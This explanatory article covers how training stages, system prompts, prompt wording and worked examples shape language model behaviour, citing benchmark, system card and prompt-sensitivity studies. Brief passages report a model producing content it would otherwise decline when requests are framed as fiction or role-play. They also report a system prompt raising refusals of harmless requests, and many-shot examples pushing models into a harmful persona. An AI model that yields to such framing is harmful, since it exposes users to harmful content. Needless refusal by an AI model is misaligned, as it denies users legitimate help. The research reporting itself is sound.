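# How prompts, data labels and data curation shape the behaviour of language models

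## How prompts, labels and training documents reach a model's output

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use it. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, which may include instructions from the company running the service, the user's message, worked examples and retrieved documents.

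A model with weights θ gives the token xₜ the probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a behaviour, such as refusing a request, is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as refusals. Anyone who wants more or fewer refusals can change the context with a prompt, or change θ with training documents and human judgements well before the user types anything.

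### From documents to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing. At each position in a document, the training program checks how probable the model made the token that follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The next token serves as the label and the preceding text serves as the prompt, so people don't need to write either, but they do choose which documents to include. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that developers usually gather pages from sources such as Common Crawl (a non-profit snapshot of billions of web pages), reduce them to clean plain text, give extra weight to sources like Wikipedia and books, and remove duplicates.

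Companies disclose little more than an outline of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, from sources that include crawled websites, licensed and private datasets, printed texts, chats from users who allowed it, and text generated by other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, reports roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in its pretraining data. The largest of the six models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in all. Prompts therefore affect even pretraining, since somebody had to tell the generating model what to write.

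Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective set of documents. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, with longer documents and more reasoning and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on another fully open model family, describes using 100 billion tokens, followed by 50 or 100 billion more to help the model handle long texts. Both teams also included material to prepare the model to be an assistant. The Olmo team used instructions and written-out reasoning, and the K2 Team used records of a model completing tasks with tools, formatted as chats. Midtraining is hard to study outside such open projects. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that leading coding models are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, but their developers rarely explain in technical reports how they built, filtered or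 weighted the data.

These two stages produce a base model, which continues text and does not consistently answer questions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that it may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in its training data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and people's judgements directly shape this stage. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of requests paired with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million such examples, of which about 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. The amount of fine-tuning varies widely between projects. K2's largest model processed 330 billion tokens during fine-tuning, more than Olmo 3 used for midtraining.

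Some of the examples come from other models and some from hired workers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a project of several hundred people for the data company Mercor. One of them, Katya, was a former freelance journalist who had moved into content marketing. The workers wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took hours. The managers never told Katya whose model the work was for. A single worker on such a project writes the prompt, the label and the standard for judging other answers, within the client's brief.

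Preference training requires less writing. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer uses those choices to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Models can also supply the pairs. Olmo 3's developers built 150,000 pairs without annotators, for instance by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of pairs. The model attempts a task, the attempt is graded, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For K2's largest model, the team trained five separate experts this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with knowing when to abstain, and then merged their weights into one model. A program can grade code by running it but can't tell whether an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions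 of dollars to write grading criteria for work of that sort, according to 凤凰网.

Developers also choose the order of these steps. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks models through post-training, describes several sequences. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference training and ended with a separate alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

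The model's weights stop changing at deployment. The company that offers the service writes a system prompt, which is placed before the user's message, and software may add search results or files. Nobody labels data at this stage, although a user's thumbs-up can end up in the training data of a later model. How best to write a prompt still depends on the model's earlier training. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for businesses building on that model, has a section on instructions written for earlier models.

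### Four ways to compare influences

Developers disagree about which of these stages contributes most to improvement. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) sorts them into five camps. One works on the model's architecture and training objective, one on pretraining data, one on post-training and one on the engineering that allows larger training runs. The fifth, the "context engineers", treat the model as a fixed black box and change only its input. Raffel caricatures each camp as convinced that its own work matters most, and he doubts that development really divides this way. For instance, a pretraining filter might work better if its designers knew which behaviours post-training was meant to bring out.

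Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

**Size** is how far a behaviour moves when someone goes from one realistic choice to another. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives results for the same weights with and without the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's own chat service. The test put harmful requests to the model in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. The share was 96.34% without the system prompt and 98.54% with it. Five recent Claude models, all without a system prompt, ranged from 96.34% to 97.46%. Adding the prompt to Opus 5 therefore moved the result by 2.2 points, about twice the spread between differently trained models.

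All five models had been through Anthropic's safety training, so the comparison covers a very narrow range of training choices and does not show that prompts are stronger than training. Adding a model without any safety training would presumably widen the spread a great deal. The comparison is also flawed because the results without the prompt average over runs with and without extended reasoning, while those on claude.ai always had reasoning switched on, so some of the 2.2 points may be due to reasoning.

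**Cost** varies widely between stages. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3, took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, with around 47 days for pretraining and midtraining and 9 for post-training. They estimate the total at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. Human labels cost extra, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) indicates the upper end of pay. If people judged 150,000 preference pairs at five minutes each, for example, the work would cost $5 million at the lawyers' rate, more than all of Olmo 3's computing. At the $45 an hour that first drew Katya to the work, it would cost about $560,000. A system prompt takes an afternoon to write and adds a little computing to every request. It can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. With the claude.ai prompt, Opus 5 refused 0.47% of harmless requests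 on sensitive subjects, up from 0.09%.

**Reach** is whether an effect extends to situations that nobody trained for or tested. The claude.ai prompt has no effect outside claude.ai. Businesses that use Opus 5 through its API get the same weights without the prompt, and Anthropic urges them to add comparable safeguards where minors or bad actors may be among the users. In long test conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout 86% of them without the prompt and 99% with it. Training changes the weights, so it applies for every customer, but its effects can still fail to extend to some kinds of request. Opus 5's remaining failures clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play, where it produced content that it might otherwise have declined.

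**Survival** is how well an effect holds up under later training or a new prompt. A system prompt lasts until somebody deletes it. Changes to the weights last longer, though the next stage of training can mask them or bring out unexpected effects. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that the usual quick measurements on a base model did not reliably predict its performance after post-training, so it put every candidate through the same round of fine-tuning before comparing them. A short, late stage of training can also correct problems from a longer, earlier one. K2's smaller models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long training on extended tasks, and the team added a brief final stage, trained on examples of the models' own looping, to counter this.

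The order of two influences can easily reverse depending on which of the four measures is used. One example is the claude.ai prompt compared with everything Anthropic changed in training between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On harmful requests without a system prompt, the new training lowered the harmless rate by 1.1 points. The prompt more than made up for that at almost no cost, so it ranks higher on size and cost. The training change ranks higher on reach and survival, because it affects every customer and stays in place whatever system prompt a customer writes. Someone who runs a single chat service therefore has good reason to rank the prompt first, but a regulator thinking about all the uses of the model does not.

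### The starting point matters

Effect sizes are also hard to compare in percentage points because a percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −4.6 at 1%. The same step in log-odds is a larger change in percentage points near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

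Suppose a deployer adds the instruction "ask before deleting any file", and this raises the log-odds of asking by 1.5 in any model that receives it. A model that already asks half the time would then ask 82% of the time. A second model, which post-training has taught to ask 95% of the time, would rise only to 98.8%, and a third that asks 1% of the time would rise to 4.3%. An experimenter testing the first model would report a gain of 32 points and call the instruction powerful, while one testing the second would find a gain of less than 4 points and might not bother with it. The instruction raised the log-odds equally in both models, but training had already taught the second to ask more often. The second model's failures would still fall from 5% to 1.2%, a larger proportional cut than the first model's fall from 50% to 18%.

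The Opus 5 figures show the same effect in real data. The system prompt raised the harmless rate on harmful requests by 2.2 percentage points and the rate of unnecessary refusals by only 0.38 points. On the log-odds scale, the refusals shifted more, by about 1.7 compared with about 0.9 for the harmless rate, because they started very close to zero. Percentage points matter more to users because they reflect the share of conversations that change, but log-odds are a better measure of how strongly a prompt influences the model.

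There is a theoretical reason to expect influences to add up on this scale. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether language models behave accordingly. They asked models of seven to nine billion parameters whether various statements were something they would say, after first showing them up to 128 answers in the voice of a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

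log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the model's starting inclination, N the number of examples in the context, and γ and α constants fitted to the data. As N grows, the log-odds rise smoothly while the probability traces an S: little happens at first, then the behaviour switches over quickly, then it levels off. The team also shifted the starting point by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, a method known as steering, which contributes one more term to the sum. Predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98.

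The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over, N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the model's initial bias against the persona (−b) would quadruple the number of examples needed. Post-training that suppresses a behaviour can therefore make it much harder, but not impossible, to bring back by prompting.

Bigelow and colleagues moved the starting point only by steering, not by training, and nearly all their questions had only two possible answers. Interpreting b as the effect of training is a natural extension of their result, but they did not test it. The invented example also assumes that the instruction pushes every model equally hard. Fine-tuning on instructions is partly meant to make models respond to them more strongly. If it does, training changes both the starting point and the size of the push.

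## Wording and layout of the prompt

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but its meaning does not. The edit might replace a word with a synonym, reorder a sentence, or number the answer options (1) and (2) instead of A and B. Next-token probabilities depend on every token in the context, so any such edit shifts them a little. Researchers disagree about how often it also changes the answer. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers and whether they looked at averages or single questions.

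### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied layout alone. They wrote a grammar covering the parts of a template that carry no meaning, such as the punctuation after a field's name, capitalisation, spacing and the style of numbering. Their program, FormatSpread, draws formats from this grammar that an ordinary user might choose. It then estimates the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so the program uses half its evaluations to search for the best format and half to search for the worst.

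Across 53 classification tasks, each tested with ten prompt formats, the median spread in accuracy between formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Later papers often quote the 76-point figure, but the median is a better guide to a typical task. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect of format.

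A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison of models made with one format may not hold with another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, another format reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. They recommend averaging over many templates to measure a model's robustness. For someone building a product, they recommend comparing models using each one's best prompt, since the product would use that prompt.

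Cao and colleagues concentrated on the worst wording a user might pick. Their figures, cited in Sadrieh's master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), show that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best. It did better on average than the 7-billion-parameter model, but its standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher (0.156 compared with 0.133). Few users would pick the worst prompt, and testing more prompts can lower the minimum but not raise it. Still, nobody could have guessed from the average that the minimum was so low.

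### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity came from bad scoring. Many benchmarks, including most of Sclar and colleagues' tests, compare the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and take the highest instead of letting the model write an answer. A model that would have written "the answer is photosynthesis" may give all four letters low probabilities, and their ranking then means little. Other benchmarks search the model's text for a fixed pattern and mark everything else wrong. When a new template changes only the form of a correct answer, rigid scoring can count the change as a mistake.

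Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Where they could, they compared rigid scoring with an LLM judge, a second language model that checks whether the reply matches the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under rigid scoring and 0.005 under the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order, was 0.30 under rigid scoring and 0.92 under the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rigid scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and the correlation was about 0.96 with either method.

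On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's main figure for that benchmark, 0.90, also includes three proprietary models. Rankings are easier to keep stable when some models are clearly stronger than others.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives further evidence against scoring by probability. Its method, ParaEval, scores each answer option by the most probable of several paraphrases. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, even in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. The standard method had therefore been measuring the options' phrasing as well as the models' knowledge.

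Hua and colleagues also checked the judge against human graders. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They agreed closely with the judge, and Hua and colleagues treat their ratings as proof that templates hardly matter. But on only 73% of the questions were the answers under all 12 templates either all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond, which has the hardest questions.

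Requiring 12 identical results is a strict standard, since one odd answer is enough to fail it, and 50 questions is a small sample. Rigid scoring can't explain the changes, though, because people graded the answers. Hua and colleagues showed that average scores are much steadier than earlier work suggested, but not that individual answers are.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Rewording a prompt can change many answers but leave average accuracy the same, because the gains and losses cancel out. If a new wording corrects g answers out of n and makes b others wrong, accuracy changes by (g − b)/n, but the share of answers that switch between right and wrong is (g + b)/n.

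Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how paraphrasing affected average accuracy and results on individual questions for 13 models on four benchmarks. They filtered out paraphrases that had changed the meaning, and had the models always pick the most probable token to remove randomness. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but results on individual questions changed far more. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and by majority vote over the paraphrases, yet its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the two for 23% of questions. GPT-4.1 was steadier, scoring 94.0% with the original wording and 93.6% by majority vote on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but for 15% of the problems some wordings led to a correct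 answer and others did not.

Researchers have proposed several measures that work question by question. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, defined the PromptSensiScore. For one question, it is the average difference in score over all pairs of prompts:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / C(|P|, 2)

Here Y(p) is the score under prompt p, and C(|P|, 2) is the number of pairs. The model's overall PromptSensiScore is the mean of S over all questions, and Zhuo and colleagues consider a model robust if this mean is below 0.1. Faghih and colleagues report strict accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, and best-case accuracy, the share it gets right under at least one.

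Sadrieh's interaction fraction distinguishes bad templates from bad matches between a template and a question. It is 1 minus the ratio of the global span to the local span. The global span is the spread that Sclar and colleagues used. The local span is the gap between the best and worst scores across templates on each question, averaged over the questions.

The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 questions and two prompt wordings. In the first, the model answers 80 questions correctly with each wording, but only 70 with both. In the second, it answers 80 correctly with the first wording and only 60 of those 80 with the second.

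| Measure | Answers change in both directions | One wording is simply worse |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0 points | 20 points |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Strict accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Best-case accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Interaction fraction | 100% | 0% |

The spread does not detect the first case, and the PromptSensiScore does not distinguish between the two. The difference matters when choosing a template, because using the first wording throughout solves the problem in the second case, but neither wording is better in the first.

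Real models fall in between. Across four small models and 11 test datasets, Sadrieh found an average interaction fraction of 54%, so comparing whole templates would miss more than half of the variation on individual questions. The fraction was above 70% on WiC, a test of word meanings, and on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. It also fell with size, from 66% to 41% between the smaller and larger Qwen models. Finding the single best template would therefore, for the most part, not have made these models reliable.

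Because best-case accuracy was high, Faghih and colleagues suggested that models often store an answer but fail to retrieve it under some wordings. When they had models paraphrase each question before answering it, six of seven gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. For several of the six, the main change was that they attempted more questions. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%. GPT-4.1 made a small but real improvement, gaining 2.4 points with almost no increase in errors.

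### Why a small edit can change an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Call the states for two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁, and let y be the correct next token. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion (which treats the model as a straight line over short distances) gives approximately

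log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ describes how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change can be no larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the states:

|Δ log p(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the model's internal states for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers. If the model gradually discarded wording and kept only meaning, this distance would shrink. Liu and Chu saw roughly that in an image classifier, where pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama, the gradient got smaller in later layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. Forcing the two states to coincide at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity.

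This shows where differences in wording could have an effect, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be, because the inequality sets only an upper limit. The approximation behind the inequality is weakest when the states are far apart, as they are in later layers. Some of the growth may also come from hidden states getting longer with depth. None of the models had more than four billion parameters.

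Rewording a prompt shifts the log-odds of an answer, so the same rewording can reverse a near-tie and leave a confident answer unchanged. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wording when they gave the correct answer a high probability. This pattern would also explain why Hua and colleagues' human ratings varied most on GPQA Diamond. A model has more near-ties on hard questions, so a small shift can change more of its answers.

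Zhuo and colleagues found that adding even one worked example made answers steadier. But the character used to separate examples can also change the results. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only this character, trying 30 options on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The gap between the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Larger size didn't reduce the gap on CommonsenseQA, where it was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29 for the 8-billion one.

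GPT-4o scored 79% on MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33% with "?". Its mean over all the characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the question mark was an exception and most of the scores were much closer together. Some of the loss may come from scoring, if an unusual separator changes the format of the answer.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B which separator the prompt uses raised its score by 14 points, which suggests the model had trouble working out where one example ended and the next began. A question mark between examples could confuse a human reader too, so changing the separator is a less pure test of wording than a good paraphrase. The order and labels of the examples can also change what the model learns from them.

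### Training on many phrasings

Developers can try to remove a model's sensitivity to wording by fine-tuning it on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 others. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which here gives the direction that would make the correct answer more probable. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

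Sadrieh's remedy for these conflicts, Prompt-TIES, first sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each gradient to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three phrasings push a weight by +3, +2 and −4, the total is positive, so the method averages the first two and moves the weight in proportion to 2.5. An ordinary average would give 0.33. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops random entries instead of the smallest.

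Excluding questions that the model never solved, both methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question on the two smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B also became more accurate than with any other method, but Llama-3.2-1B lost some accuracy. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and suspects that LoRA updates don't align well enough to merge weight by weight. The experiment changed model size and training method together, so it can't show whether the methods would work on a large model trained in full.

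Shuffling all the phrasings together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it did little to make individual answers more consistent. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of a model's average score. Greater consistency also isn't always an improvement. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama-3.2-1B's answers had varied, and the model trained with Prompt-TIES got one of them wrong under every template.

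The main results use Rouge-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring could apply. However, Sadrieh inspected a sample of outputs by hand and found them in the expected format. When Sadrieh repeated the tests by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank, whereas in Hua and colleagues' tests this method had widened it. Scoring by probability can evidently understate sensitivity as well as exaggerate it.

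### When the answer is a decision

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three commercial models a table of gene measurements and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Two versions of the request used the same data, but one emphasised statistical significance more and the other emphasised the size of the effect. Riasat compared the two lists by dividing the number of genes they shared by the number that appeared in either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74, or about 17 shared genes if both lists were full, while Gemini 3 scored 0.08, or about three. Both models gave almost the same list every time Riasat repeated a request, so checking only for repeatability would not have revealed the effect of the wording.

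A human analyst might also rank genes differently when told to stress effect size, so the wording had arguably changed the task. Claude Opus 4.5 gave identical lists for both requests, but that does not prove it is reliable. In another ranking task on the same table, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

The medical evidence is more limited. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In one example, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. When the sentences were reordered, it chose pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that needs different treatment. This shows that reordering can change a diagnosis, but one example can't establish how often that happens.

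*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger test, in which rewording the prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of four models. A model rewrote 285 prompts about decisions, with questions such as "Which would you deal with first, and why?" Two other models rejected rewrites that had changed the meaning, which left 262. Choices on individual prompts could still have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out.

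### Current models

In recent systems, a careful paraphrase usually has little effect on an average score, as *When Protection Overrides Consequences* and *KairosAgent* (2026) both found. *KairosAgent* reworded part of a forecasting agent's system prompt, and accuracy changed by −1.95, +0.17 and +1.71 points in three subject areas. Unusual layouts may still be risky. The large swings that Su and colleagues found were in models released in 2024, but newer models may also be affected.

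Individual answers are less reliable, even in the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family differed in names, clause order or picture details, but were meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On average, they answered all four questions correctly four times each in 85.8% of families.

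That drop looks larger than it is, because passing a family takes 16 correct answers in a row. A model that was right 99% of the time, with random errors, would pass only 85% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and on 97.5% of questions when it had to answer the same one correctly four times, so chance explained few of its errors. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer every version in a family correctly, which shows that its failures depended almost entirely on which version of a question it received.

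Sensitivity to wording explains only part of this. The changes could alter the correct answer, and more than half of the families included images. Some versions were probably just harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and rarely on the other three. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are higher than on ordinary simple questions. Still, in most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time, so these models usually had the skill but failed to apply it to one version.

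Faghih and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models were more consistent across paraphrases when they reasoned more before answering. Larger models were also more consistent, but neither more reasoning nor greater size eliminated the inconsistency. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it got entirely right from 63.1% to 80.5%. The gain was 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on visual questions.

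## Instructions, examples and system prompts

People who write prompts usually try to change the content as well as the wording, by adding worked examples, explaining how to approach the task, or setting standing rules in a system prompt. These additions can greatly change a model's behaviour, though not always for the reason the writer expected.

### What examples convey

A demonstration is an input paired with its output in the model's context, such as a film review followed by the word "positive". Models can learn a task from a few demonstrations without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Demonstrations show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible, how to lay out an answer, and which answer goes with which input. In ordinary machine learning, the purpose of an example is to teach the link between input and answer.

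In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels in demonstrations matter. They gave six models, up to the size of GPT-3, 16 demonstrations for each of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, then replaced the correct labels with random ones from the permitted set. Performance fell by no more than five points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When there are only two possible labels, about half the random ones are correct by chance, so the team also tested demonstrations with only wrong labels. In three of four set-ups, these demonstrations still provided at least 92% of their usual benefit. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10 points but remained better than with no demonstrations.

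Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

One explanation is that demonstrations mostly tell the model which task it is doing, and that it learned to do the task in pretraining. Min and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Xie and colleagues, who described in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Let D be the demonstrations, x the new input, y the answer and c a possible task. Then

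p(y | D, x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | D, x)

where the sum runs over the tasks c. Pretraining supplies the first factor, the model's ability to do each task. The demonstrations affect only the second, which is how likely each task is. A glowing film review labelled "negative" is a bad example of sentiment classification, but it's still good evidence that the task is sentiment classification. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona examples, in which evidence from the context adds to a starting inclination, comes from the same family of ideas.

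Researchers at Anthropic proposed a more mechanical explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022). They found components inside models that search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. These components can continue patterns that never appeared in pretraining. This explanation is compatible with the earlier account of what the model computes, because it describes part of how the model computes it.

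### Bias and order

The order of demonstrations greatly affected the accuracy of early models, though it would have had little effect if demonstrations only identified the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four reviews.

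They traced the instability to three biases:

- The model favoured the label that appeared most often among the demonstrations.
- It also favoured labels near the end. After three positive examples and one final negative one, it called nearly 90% of reviews negative.
- It preferred words that are common in pretraining data. In a balanced test with 14 topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

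These biases mostly shift all of a model's answers in one direction, so Zhao and colleagues could measure the shift and remove it. Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the test input with something empty, such as "N/A", and measures the probability the model gives each answer. It then divides each answer's probability for the real input by its probability for the empty one. With one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of being positive would then count as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is about 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 is about 1.05. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 0.48 from the score for "positive". Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

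Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found that accuracy still varied widely between orders after calibration. They also couldn't find a rule for good orders. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. The orders' scores on two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

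Their remedy was to have the model generate unlabelled test inputs, then choose the order of examples that spread its predicted labels most evenly. This works because bad orders usually made the model give almost everything the same label. Across 11 tasks, choosing orders this way, or by a related measure of the model's confidence, improved performance by a relative 13%.

### Stronger models and more examples

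Later experiments changed researchers' understanding of labels more than their understanding of order. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative". Small models mostly kept answering as usual. The largest models followed the reversed labels, so they scored well below chance when graded against the original labels. Unlike random labels, reversed labels follow a rule, and a strong enough model learns it even though it contradicts the meaning of the words.

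More examples help in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), used models that could take hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. When they reversed the sentiment labels, the models' accuracy at predicting the reversed labels was below normal with a few examples but close to normal with many more. Min and colleagues' result describes 2022 models given 16 examples, so developers today shouldn't conclude from it that wrong labels in a prompt are harmless.

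Order still matters, but much less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets of examples. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of two points puts the best and worst of ten orders about six points apart, compared with 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' extreme case. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models, so newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive.

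Finding a good order for the examples is also easier with spare labelled data. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the best. On classification tasks, that order was about 99% as accurate on new questions as the order that turned out to be best for them. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

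*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) measures how much examples help by comparing several prompting approaches on six datasets, with 200 test questions from each. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 74.5% |
| 100 fixed examples | 76.9% |
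| 200 fixed examples | 77.8% |
| 300 fixed examples | 76.9% |
| 5 examples chosen for each question from a pool of 300 | 78.3% |

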